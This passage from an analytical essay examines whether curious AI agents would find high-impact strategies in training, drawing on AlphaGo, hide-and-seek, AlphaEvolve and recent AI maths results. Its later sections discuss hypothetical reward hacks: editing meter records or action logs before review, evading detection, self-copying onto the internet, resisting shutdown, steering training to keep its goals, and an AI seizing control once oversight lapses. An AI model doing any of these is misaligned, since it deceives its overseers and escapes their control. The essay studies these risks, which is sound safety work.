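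Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents which investigate more also do their ordinary work better. The prompt that led agents to use the most solutions also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which supports this conclusion. Their experiment with tools doesn't support it, because giving agents a special file editor improved their results on software tasks but made them less likely to use a solution after seeing it. An agent with good tools and a familiar kind of task may have less to gain from investigating.

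The experiments are stronger evidence about these three models than about language models in general. Stronger models have appeared since, and the effect of extra reasoning suggests that some of them would notice more. But the models tested acted on far fewer than 90 per cent of surprises, and even a rate of 90 per cent gave only an 11 per cent chance of completing 200 steps. A planted solution isn't an error, and agents may notice a failed test more readily than a useful file. Even so, an agent may not take in information that appears on the screen.

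### When a language model would count as curious

Amayuelas and colleagues set five conditions for calling a language-model agent curious:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions according to how much it expects them to improve those predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its *context*, the text that the model can take into account at one time.
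5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four can be curious about a subject that people have given it. Only open-ended curiosity requires the fifth.

The researchers conclude that current agents only sample and don't explore out of curiosity. An agent may try many actions and read the results, but this changes only the network's input, not the network itself. Storing notes or useful pieces of code doesn't solve this by itself, because the agent still doesn't choose actions for what they would teach it. Discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve search very effectively, but people define the problems. The researchers name a few experimental systems that come closer. In one, AutoDiscovery, a language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment, and the size of the change guides the search for the next hypothesis, although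 people still choose the data it studies.

The main argument against this verdict is that a model can learn without changing its weights. A model shown five examples of an invented code may decode the sixth. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Some work suggests it resembles updating beliefs by the rules of probability, with the model's predictions settling on whichever explanation fits the examples. An agent that has read the results of ten experiments may therefore predict the eleventh better.

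Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning could meet the first two conditions. They argue that it doesn't meet the third, because better predictions don't make an agent choose informative actions. In their view it also doesn't meet the fourth, because what the model learns from the text is lost once the text is no longer in its context.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, study how one might build the third condition on top of in-context learning. They train a separate policy to choose actions, while a pretrained model with fixed weights predicts what will happen. One of their rewards credits the agent for an observation if the model's later predictions are better with that observation in its context than without it. Older learning-progress methods are slow because they retrain a world model after every action,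 which this approach avoids.

They prove that no reward of this kind can measure information gain correctly in every environment, because an observation can improve predictions without teaching the agent how anything works. An agent that already knows everything about how ovens heat up can still predict an oven's temperature at 12:01 much better if it reads the temperature at noon. The reward counts this improvement as learning. In theory, testing only predictions about the distant future could avoid the error, but current models handle such long gaps badly.

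The problem disappears when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, for example when a chemist tests a fresh sample each time. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the number of experiments grows. In controlled tests, Elmoznino and colleagues trained policies that chose their experiments very well. The reward may still be useful elsewhere despite their impossibility proof, because a slightly wrong reward can still guide an agent to good experiments. But the method has no guarantee for factory work, where each action changes the conditions for the next.

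The five conditions demand more than curious behaviour, which only requires an agent to investigate what it doesn't understand. To test the third condition, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and whether it loses that preference when developers remove its reward for learning. An agent that investigates purely because the results help with its task has no such reward, so it would fail the test however well it explored. Their verdict therefore concerns a curiosity drive more than the ability to explore. They also limit it to systems whose design one can inspect. If the relevant computation might be happening inside the network, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

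### Human data or experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They accept that human data has made exploration less necessary, but think the field gave up something valuable by relying on that data. They write that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

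The opposite view is that human data is enough, because it contains most of the methods a useful AGI would need. Developers would only have to get a model to choose the right method and use it reliably. Two results support this view. Yue and colleagues found that the base models could already solve many problems they usually got wrong, and RLVR has produced large gains by making good attempts more common. A single model can also draw on chemistry, economics and software at once, so it could combine methods that no one person knows.

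But RLVR is already a way of learning from experience. The model learns which of its attempts work, which isn't in the text people wrote, and a program can check millions of attempts with little compute. The dispute is therefore about how much more a model that starts from human data could learn from experience. It can learn a lot this way in games such as Go, but where attempts are slow, as in vaccine trials, what people have written is much more useful.

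Models' failures so far don't settle this for either side. If every step of an oven-free production process is already in the chemical literature, a pretrained model might find the process with enough attempts and a way to check them. But if one step is missing, pretraining could even make the search harder, because nearly everything written about making such goods assumes an oven.

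## What AI systems have discovered, and what drove the search

AI systems have already found strategies and proofs that nobody showed them. To judge whether curiosity was responsible, we can ask four questions about each discovery:

1. Who chose the problem?
2. What made the system's attempts differ from one another?
3. Did the system make the discovery in training, or later, in use?
4. Was the discovery a tactic (a way to win a game), a result (such as a proof) or a working technology?

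If people chose the problem and something other than curiosity produced the variety, the case counts against the view that finding new strategies requires a curiosity drive. The last step of the claim is about high-impact strategies found in training, so it also matters when the discovery was made and what kind it was.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game astonished the professional commentators. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand.

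AlphaGo chose its moves by *tree search*, which means trying out many possible continuations in simulation before making a real move. At each simulated position, the search tried the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Silver, Huang and colleagues explain the method in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). Q(a) is the average outcome of the simulations that tried the move, and P(a) is the probability that a network trained on human games gave it. n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from this position. The constant c sets the weight of the second part, the exploration term.

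Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 10,000 tries from some position. A natural-looking move has a probability of 0.4, an average outcome of 0.50 and 8,000 tries, so the exploration term adds 0.005. A strange move has a probability of 0.001 and no tries, so the term adds 0.1. If the search gives untried moves a starting value of 0.45, the strange move has the higher total, 0.55 against 0.505, and the search tries it. If the simulations go badly, the move's average falls and the search turns to other moves. If they go well, the search keeps trying it. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

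AlphaGo's exploration term for a move shrinks each time the search tries that move, much like the count bonuses that help agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But AlphaGo had no curiosity drive, because it never earned a reward for trying something unfamiliar. The term only directed exploration by deciding which simulations to run, and AlphaGo ran them to win.

Human games also supplied some of the variety. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, the search worked better with the network that imitated people than with a stronger network trained by self-play. They suggest that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning trains a network to pick the single best one. Training a language model on its own attempts narrows its range in a similar way.

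AlphaGo's search found move 37 during a match, not in training, although AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from millions of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a clearer case of discovery in training. It learned without any human games, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. To keep the games varied, the researchers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

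### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the opposite. No agent was rewarded for touching an object, but over hundreds of millions of episodes each team learned to use the objects against the other team.

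| Episodes so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps away and lock them before the seekers can move |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
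| Later still | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. An agent could ride a box only because the simulation let it push itself along while standing on something. The researchers hadn't intended this as a way to travel.

Competition explains why the agents didn't stop at running and chasing. Once the hiders had a shelter, chasing stopped earning the seekers rewards, so they had to find a new strategy, which then gave the hiders a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others trained without opponents and rewarded for novelty, using methods that included count-based bonuses and random network distillation. The agents without opponents moved objects but didn't learn to build shelters or use ramps as tools.

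This is good evidence that competition can produce new strategies where a novelty bonus doesn't. It is weaker evidence against curiosity in general, because an agent with nobody to hide from has no reason to build a shelter. A fairer test would be to add the bonus to the competition and see whether the strategies appeared sooner. The skills were fairly specialised, since practice at hide-and-seek gave agents only a modest advantage in learning other tasks with the same objects.

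### Evolving programs

Language models made it possible to search for useful programs instead of moves in a game. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and a computer scores them. The best programs go into later prompts for the model to try to improve.

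One of FunSearch's problems was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. (Lines may wrap around the edges.) In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known solution had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that produced one with 512. It also found rules for packing items into containers as they arrive. In tests, these rules wasted less space than common ones.

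AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve*. Simplified, the loop has five steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
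4. A computer runs the new program and scores it.
5. The archive takes in the new program, and the loop starts again.

The archive also keeps some lower-scoring programs. Suppose one program scores 90 by fine-tuning an old method, while another scores 70 with a new method that would reach 95 after a few changes. A search that kept only the highest-scoring program would discard the new method. AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs of different kinds and lets several populations develop partly in isolation. Go-Explore, the game-playing method that records how to return to places it has visited, keeps an archive for much the same reason.

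AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. The new method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a computer can apply it repeatedly to multiply much larger ones. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to DeepMind, Google has adopted the rule, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

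The scheduling rule is a working technology, and 0.7 per cent of Google's computers is worth a lot of money. But the rule changes little outside the data centres, so it isn't a high-impact strategy. The discoveries also came while the language models were in use. The search improved the programs they wrote but didn't change the models.

Novikov and colleagues tested the archive's effect by giving the models the same starting program in every prompt. Results got worse on both kinds of problem they tried, so selection among varied programs accounted for some of the system's success. Nothing in the loop rewarded a model for learning or for being surprised.

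### Open problems in mathematics

Claims that a language model has discovered something need an extra check, because the result may already be in the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

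Seven months later, an OpenAI model made a real discovery. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows faster by a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a system for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one.

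OpenAI then published a selection of ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that does count the failures. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

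Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with more money and different set-ups, and it solved five of the problems at least once. It solved two of these in ten out of ten attempts and the other three in only four out of ten, so luck or the set-up made a difference for those three. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

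The benchmark also shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems, all produced by a model it hadn't released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. If the claims are right, the model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of the approximately 4,000 problems it attempted.

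Nobody has checked all the proofs. Leech and colleagues say that 42 per cent of the results come with a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127, or 34 per cent. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others.

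Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had already found a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

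Even if most of the results hold up, they may not contain new general methods. One manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Leech and colleagues note that it has a Lean proof and call the result unprecedented if true. They are much less sure of its originality, because the manuscript introduces a new counting technique but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A model that has read most of mathematics could find many such combinations, which would be extremely useful and would also fit the view that human data already contains most of the methods an AI needs.

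The source of the variety is harder to establish. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, the model didn't need a population of programs or competing agents, and any search happened in its own reasoning. But the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model themselves. OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

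There is some doubt about who chose the problems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI posed them, but several mathematicians thought some were too specialised, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. They suggested that the model poses some of its own problems. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

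There is also no good evidence that the model made these discoveries in training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came out of an evaluation, which OpenAI had expanded because its models were already doing well on the older tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the model resolved more than 100 problems "in less than a month of training", but that could mean the model had been training for less than a month when OpenAI tested it. The phrase doesn't show that the model earned rewards for solving these problems, which reinforcement would require.

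People supplied the motive for work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars running its model on the prize problems only after hearing that its competitor Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A large group of agents reached a proof in about 88 hours. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The institute that awards the prize has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

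Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists have used the hypothesis to argue that many practical tasks have no fast solution. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) points out that even a correct disproof wouldn't automatically provide faster algorithms for those tasks. Somebody would still have to find them, write the software and show that it saves time on real problems before the result led to a new technology.

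### Biology and AI research

In September 2026, Reuters published *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then published a different account, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people chose the problem and had done much of the work before Claude contributed. Claude may still have noticed something the group missed, but nobody can credit the whole discovery to its search.

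AI research is a useful test because researchers can give an agent a question they have answered but not yet published, so the agent can't have read the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from two unpublished papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering needed to run the experiments, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and newer models may do better.

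### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the problem | Source of variety | When | Kind of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, move 37 | People | Tree search and human games | In use | Tactic |
| AlphaGo Zero | People | Self-play, tree search and random noise | In training | Tactics |
| Hide-and-seek | People set the game, and each team made new problems for the other | Competition and random actions | In training | Tactics |
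| FunSearch | People | A language model and selection among programs | In use | Results and packing rules |
| AlphaEvolve | People | Language models and selection among programs | In use | Results and small working technologies |
| Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | People | The model's reasoning and repeated attempts | In use | Results |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, though the model may have posed some | Reportedly the model's reasoning in single attempts | In an evaluation | Results, many unchecked |
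| Navier–Stokes | People | Many agents | In use | Result, under review |
| Enzyme system | People, by the Copenhagen group's account | Unclear | In use | Disputed scientific finding |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | The agents' own experiments | In use | Two papers, both rejected |

The discoveries that clearly came during training are all game tactics. The only working technologies these systems have discovered are rules and programs that a computer could score quickly. None of the systems has invented anything like a factory process that needs no ovens.

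### Whether curiosity caused any of this

Where we know how a system searched, we can explain the variety in what it tried without a curiosity drive. The variety came from an exploration term in AlphaGo, from competition between the teams in hide-and-seek, and from an archive of earlier programs in AlphaEvolve. These cases are further evidence that a system doesn't need such a drive, at least to discover tactics, mathematical results and small technologies.

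It is harder to say how much each alternative contributed, because nobody has published comparisons for the model behind the October release like those for AlphaEvolve and hide-and-seek. OpenAI might have trained that model with a novelty bonus, since such bonuses have improved language models' maths scores by a few points. If it did, the bonus could have contributed to hundreds of results without anyone outside the company knowing.

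These cases also provide little evidence about choosing what to investigate, because people nearly always made that choice. A system working through a list of 4,000 problems has no opportunity to notice a more important problem that isn't on it. The squid that made Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments possible weren't on anyone's list of problems. Curiosity might matter a great deal for discoveries of this kind and hardly at all for proving a statement somebody has already written down.

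Even if OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, this wouldn't show that it was curious. A program can produce endless conjectures by changing the conditions in known theorems, without preferring the ones it would learn most from. To test whether curiosity helps, researchers could give two versions of a system the same budget and let both choose their own problems, but reward only one for learning. Mathematicians could then judge the results without knowing which version had produced them.

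## How likely a high-impact strategy is to be found during training

The last step of the claim is that a curious agent will more likely than not discover a high-impact strategy during training. For that to happen in a given episode, the environment has to make the strategy possible, the agent has to attempt it, and the attempt has to succeed before the episode ends. So the chance of a discovery in one episode is

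p = o × a × s

where

- o (opportunity) is the share of episodes in which the strategy is possible
- a (attempt) is the chance that the agent attempts it in such an episode
- s (success) is the chance that an attempt succeeds in time

To use invented numbers, suppose an oven-free production process is possible in one episode in a hundred, the agent attempts it in one in a thousand of those episodes, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Then p = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million.

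If the episodes are independent, the formula for a language model's repeated attempts at a problem also gives the chance of at least one discovery in N episodes:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Assumption | Chance per episode | Chance over a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| Curiosity makes attempts ten times as frequent | 1 in a million | 63% |
| The environment can't contain the strategy | 0 | 0 |

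The chance of discovery reaches one half when N is about 0.69/p. That takes 6.9 million episodes with the original numbers and 690,000 with the more curious agent. Curiosity can therefore make the difference between an unlikely discovery and a likely one, but multiplying the opportunities or the success rate by ten would help just as much.

A discovery changes the agent only if it scores higher than the agent's other attempts. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to save energy. Seven save 5 per cent each, and the eighth uses a new process and saves 60 per cent. If a program gives a score of 1 to any attempt that saves at least 5 per cent, all eight scores are equal and training doesn't favour the invention. If the score is the amount of energy saved, the invention gets an advantage of +2.65 and training reinforces it.

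### Many attempts at the same idea

The formula is correct only if episodes are independent, but an agent may keep having the same idea. With the original numbers, it makes about ten attempts in a million episodes. If each attempt tests a different idea with a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 10 per cent. If all ten test the same idea, and that idea either always works or never does, the chance is only 1 per cent.

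Making the agent ten times as active gives it about a hundred attempts. If it tries a hundred different ideas, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one works, but if it tries one idea a hundred times, the chance of success is still 1 per cent. Curiosity helps here only if it makes the agent's ideas more varied.

Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect. "One in a hundred" could mean that one simulated factory in a hundred has the right chemistry, or that all the factories share one chemistry model, which has a 1 per cent chance of being realistic enough. In the second case, the chance of a discovery cannot exceed 1 per cent, however long training lasts.

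The agent also changes as it learns. Training a language model on its own attempts often makes later attempts more alike, so it may try unusual strategies less often. If the chance of such an attempt halved every 100,000 episodes, the overall chance of a discovery would be about 1.4 per cent, even if training went on forever. Training that made the agent more adventurous would make these attempts more common.

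### What an episode can contain

A simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put in, including their mistakes. If a bug lets goods harden without heat, an agent may find a process that needs no oven but works only in the simulator, and training will reinforce it anyway. Training on real equipment would avoid this problem, but each trial would take longer and cost more.

Whether an AI finds a high-impact strategy also depends on the tools it has during training. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company training an AI called Alex to do scientific research through an ordinary computer. At first Alex works in a closed lab, where it can use downloaded copies of parts of the internet but can't act on the outside world. It can write and run code there, so it could discover a new algorithm, but it couldn't order chemicals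 and test a new material.

The company later gives many copies of Alex access to the real world, but keeps training the model on how well those copies do. A strategy that was impossible in the lab can therefore become possible while training continues. Cotra splits the story into two phases for simplicity, but she expects advanced systems to learn much of what they know from years of real work, with no clear line between using one model and training the next. If she is right, "during training" could cover nearly all of a system's working life, which would make the last step of the claim much easier to satisfy.

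Long projects also need long episodes. Suppose developers can run a billion steps of training, split into either a million episodes of 1,000 steps or 10,000 episodes of 100,000 steps. If the invention takes 50,000 steps, it fits only in the long episodes. With only 10,000 of those, the chance per episode has to be one in 100,000 to give the same 10 per cent chance overall.

A late reward may have little effect on what the agent learns, even if the episode is long enough to include it. Some algorithms multiply a reward by a number slightly below 1 for each step the agent has to wait. If that number is 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for only 0.0045 per cent of its value. An invention that earned 1,000 points that late would be worth less to the agent at the start than a small adjustment that earned 1 point immediately.

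### Small steps and large jumps

An agent can also arrive at a strategy it never planned. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AGI with algorithms like the human brain's might behave, explains how small errors could add up. The agent aims for X, the outcome it currently values most. Because the world is complicated, it ends up at X + ε, where ε is a small random error. If the reward there happens to be higher, the agent learns to value X + ε and aims for that next time. It misses slightly again, and its aim shifts again if the reward is higher still.

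Byrnes gives the example of an AI that gets a reward for watching films of happy people and starts making its own. While changing the settings in a video editor, it comes across a strange texture that triggers an unusually high reward. The AI finds this flaw in the reward system by accident, but it now has a reason to use the texture again.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he suggests that flattery could develop into manipulation through a similar series of small changes. He gave this argument less weight after a commenter criticized it, and he accepts that AI assistants watching the training might stop this development early.

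Exploring in small steps works best when each step increases the reward. An agent could lower an oven's temperature one degree at a time and see the metered energy use fall after each change. Below some temperature, though, the goods would no longer harden and the reward would fall, even if a different process could save far more energy. An agent that kept only improvements would have to reach that process in a single jump. If its random deviations followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, about one in six would cross a gap of one unit, but only about one in 3.5 million would cross a gap of five.

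An agent that plans ahead doesn't have to rely on such luck. Byrnes argues that people can use their understanding of the world to make unusual plans, such as coups, that work the first time. If foresight raised the success rate in the original example from 1 to 50 per cent, the chance of a discovery over a million episodes would rise from 10 to over 99 per cent.

This is a good reason to expect a capable planner to need far fewer attempts than an agent that finds improvements by chance. But people who plan a coup can learn a great deal about armies and governments beforehand, while inventing a new material may depend on a fact that nobody knows, and the agent would still have to run the experiment that revealed it.

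### Whether training can reach what it has never rewarded

If reward strengthens only the behaviour that led to it, as Turner argues, an agent can know that an action would earn a reward without being inclined to do it. For example, a factory agent could know that an oven-free process would earn a huge reward and still never try to invent one.

Turner's argument is a strong reply to the view that an agent must end up doing whatever earns the most reward. Byrnes is much more worried than Turner about what training will produce, but he partly agrees. His main example is an AI that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy could hire people or buy computing power to help with almost any task. He points out that reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible policy, so a particular agent won't necessarily adopt this strategy just because it is useful.

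An agent can use what it has learned in situations it has never met. Turner thinks learning builds on existing concepts, so someone who already runs from wolves might quickly learn, after a frightening encounter with a bear, to run from large furry animals in general. He also wrote in 2025 that his original argument had overlooked pretraining. A language model may think about rewards from the start of reinforcement learning, and training may then strengthen those thoughts.

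Cotra suggests that training on varied tasks could make an agent generalise more ambitiously. An agent trained on a narrow range of tasks can rely on rules of thumb that worked before. *Appendices*, the supplement to her essay, argues that varied tasks make such rules less useful and strengthen the agent's ability to make creative plans. The agent might then attempt an invention that nothing had rewarded before, because planning had worked on hundreds of other problems.

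This explains how an agent could think of an untried strategy, but not how often it would. Cotra assumes that training will eventually produce a creative planner, because her imaginary company wants an AI that can do advanced science and keeps improving it until it can.

The post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore how the variety of training tasks might affect how an agent thinks. In the model, the agent approaches each task either by reasoning about how to earn a reward or by using a skill specific to the task. Practice improves whichever approach it uses, and both can eventually earn a perfect score. If reasoning about the reward works better on average at first, and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on more varied tasks makes the agent more likely to end up relying mainly on this reasoning.

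If the agent rarely reasons this way at the start, it needs more variety before the habit takes over. In the simulations, the relationship is roughly

variety needed = k / qᶜ

where q is the starting chance that the agent reasons about the reward, and k and c are positive constants. If c were 0.5, for example, a starting chance a hundred times smaller would require ten times as much variety.

The post suggests that the same model could describe other habits that help on many tasks. If looking for unfamiliar methods is one of them, varied training could make attempts at invention more frequent. But the post also calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about its reward. A commenter notes that the model also leaves out how hard each approach is to learn. The model makes Cotra's expectation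 more precise, but it isn't evidence that real training works this way.

*Appendices* argues that even one success can matter. If an AI tampered with its own rewards only as an experiment, the resulting reward would immediately strengthen whatever had led it to try, unless people noticed and penalised the tampering.

How much one success matters depends on how strongly training reinforces the strategy behind it. If a success doubled the original chance of one in ten million, the next would still take five million episodes on average, and training on other tasks might undo the change before then. If a success made the strategy a hundred times as likely, the average wait would be 100,000 episodes. Byrnes notes that when developers train chatbots on human ratings, they limit how much training changes the model to prevent strange behaviour. Such a limit would also make one lucky discovery less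 likely to have a lasting effect.

### Strategies an agent might avoid on purpose

Byrnes thinks an AI that understood how training worked could avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Some people do something similar when they never smoke a first cigarette because they don't want to start craving the next one.

Suppose a factory agent has come to care about saving energy. It might refuse to tamper with the energy meter, because the reward for doing so could teach it to care about the reading instead. It would have no similar reason to avoid inventing an oven-free process, which really would save energy. The argument therefore applies more to reward hacks than to inventions, although an agent that had come to care about its ovens might avoid the invention too.

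An agent needs foresight to avoid tampering with the meter, and Byrnes points out that much of its learning may happen before it has any. It might also tamper by accident, or drift towards tampering in steps too small to notice. If the agent recognised every opportunity to tamper and avoided 99 per cent of them, a 10 per cent chance of successful tampering during training would fall to about 0.1 per cent. If it recognised only half of them, the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

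Refusing a reward isn't always the best way for an agent to preserve its goals, either. If training repeatedly replaced low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, an agent that refused rewards might be replaced, so it could better preserve its goals by collecting them. Refusing rewards makes more sense when training changes a single agent's habits a little after each experience.

### Inventions and reward hacks

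A search that could find an invention could also find a reward hack, a way to get a high reward that the designers didn't intend. For example, the factory agent might change the file that records the meter's readings.

| | Inventing an oven-free process | Changing the meter's record |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Needs realistic chemistry and a long episode | Needs access to one file |
| Attempt | Needs a new idea | Uses an idea that people have often written about |
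| Success | Takes many uncertain steps | May take only a few steps |
| Reward | May come months later | Can come in the same episode |

Suppose one episode in twenty leaves the file unprotected, the agent tries to change it in one in a thousand of those episodes, and one attempt in five succeeds. The chance per episode is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 100,000. With these numbers, which are also invented, a successful hack is almost certain within a million episodes, while the invention has only a 10 per cent chance. Even if developers caught and penalised nine successful hacks out of ten, training would still have a 63 per cent chance of rewarding at least one.

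*Appendices* gives several examples that fit the short kind of hack. An AI could edit the record of its actions before people reviewed it, or change a rating website so that a "thumbs down" counted as a "thumbs up". Cotra is unsure how often this would happen, because good security could make the opportunities rare and earning a reward in ordinary ways might be easier.

There is some evidence that training produces such behaviour. Byrnes writes that models trained with verifiable rewards have often lied and cheated, but he doesn't give a rate for estimating p. *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about how to earn a reward has emerged in training without anyone deliberately teaching it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which their agents went well beyond their assigned tasks.

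A successful hack can make an invention less likely. If the agent already gets the highest possible reward by changing the record, training won't favour a new process. Developers who want the invention therefore have to keep finding and blocking easier ways to get the reward. Byrnes thinks they can usually do this when the cheating is obvious. He worries more about cheating that nobody notices, because the agent may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to cheat.

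Some hacks are high-impact strategies. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines an AI that is rewarded based on a person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It forces the person to exercise, rather than suggesting a better exercise routine, and prevents anyone from switching it off. This hack would require planning and power in the real world, so it would be much harder to find in training than one that exploits an unprotected file.

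### Strategies first worked out in use

An agent may work out a high-impact strategy only after training has given it the necessary skills. In Cotra's story, Alex mostly does what people want while it is in the lab, because that usually earns the most reward. Once its copies can act in the real world and people lose track of what the copies are doing, seizing control may become the better strategy. To find that strategy, Alex would only need to apply its usual planning skills to its new situation, even if it had never practised a takeover in the lab.

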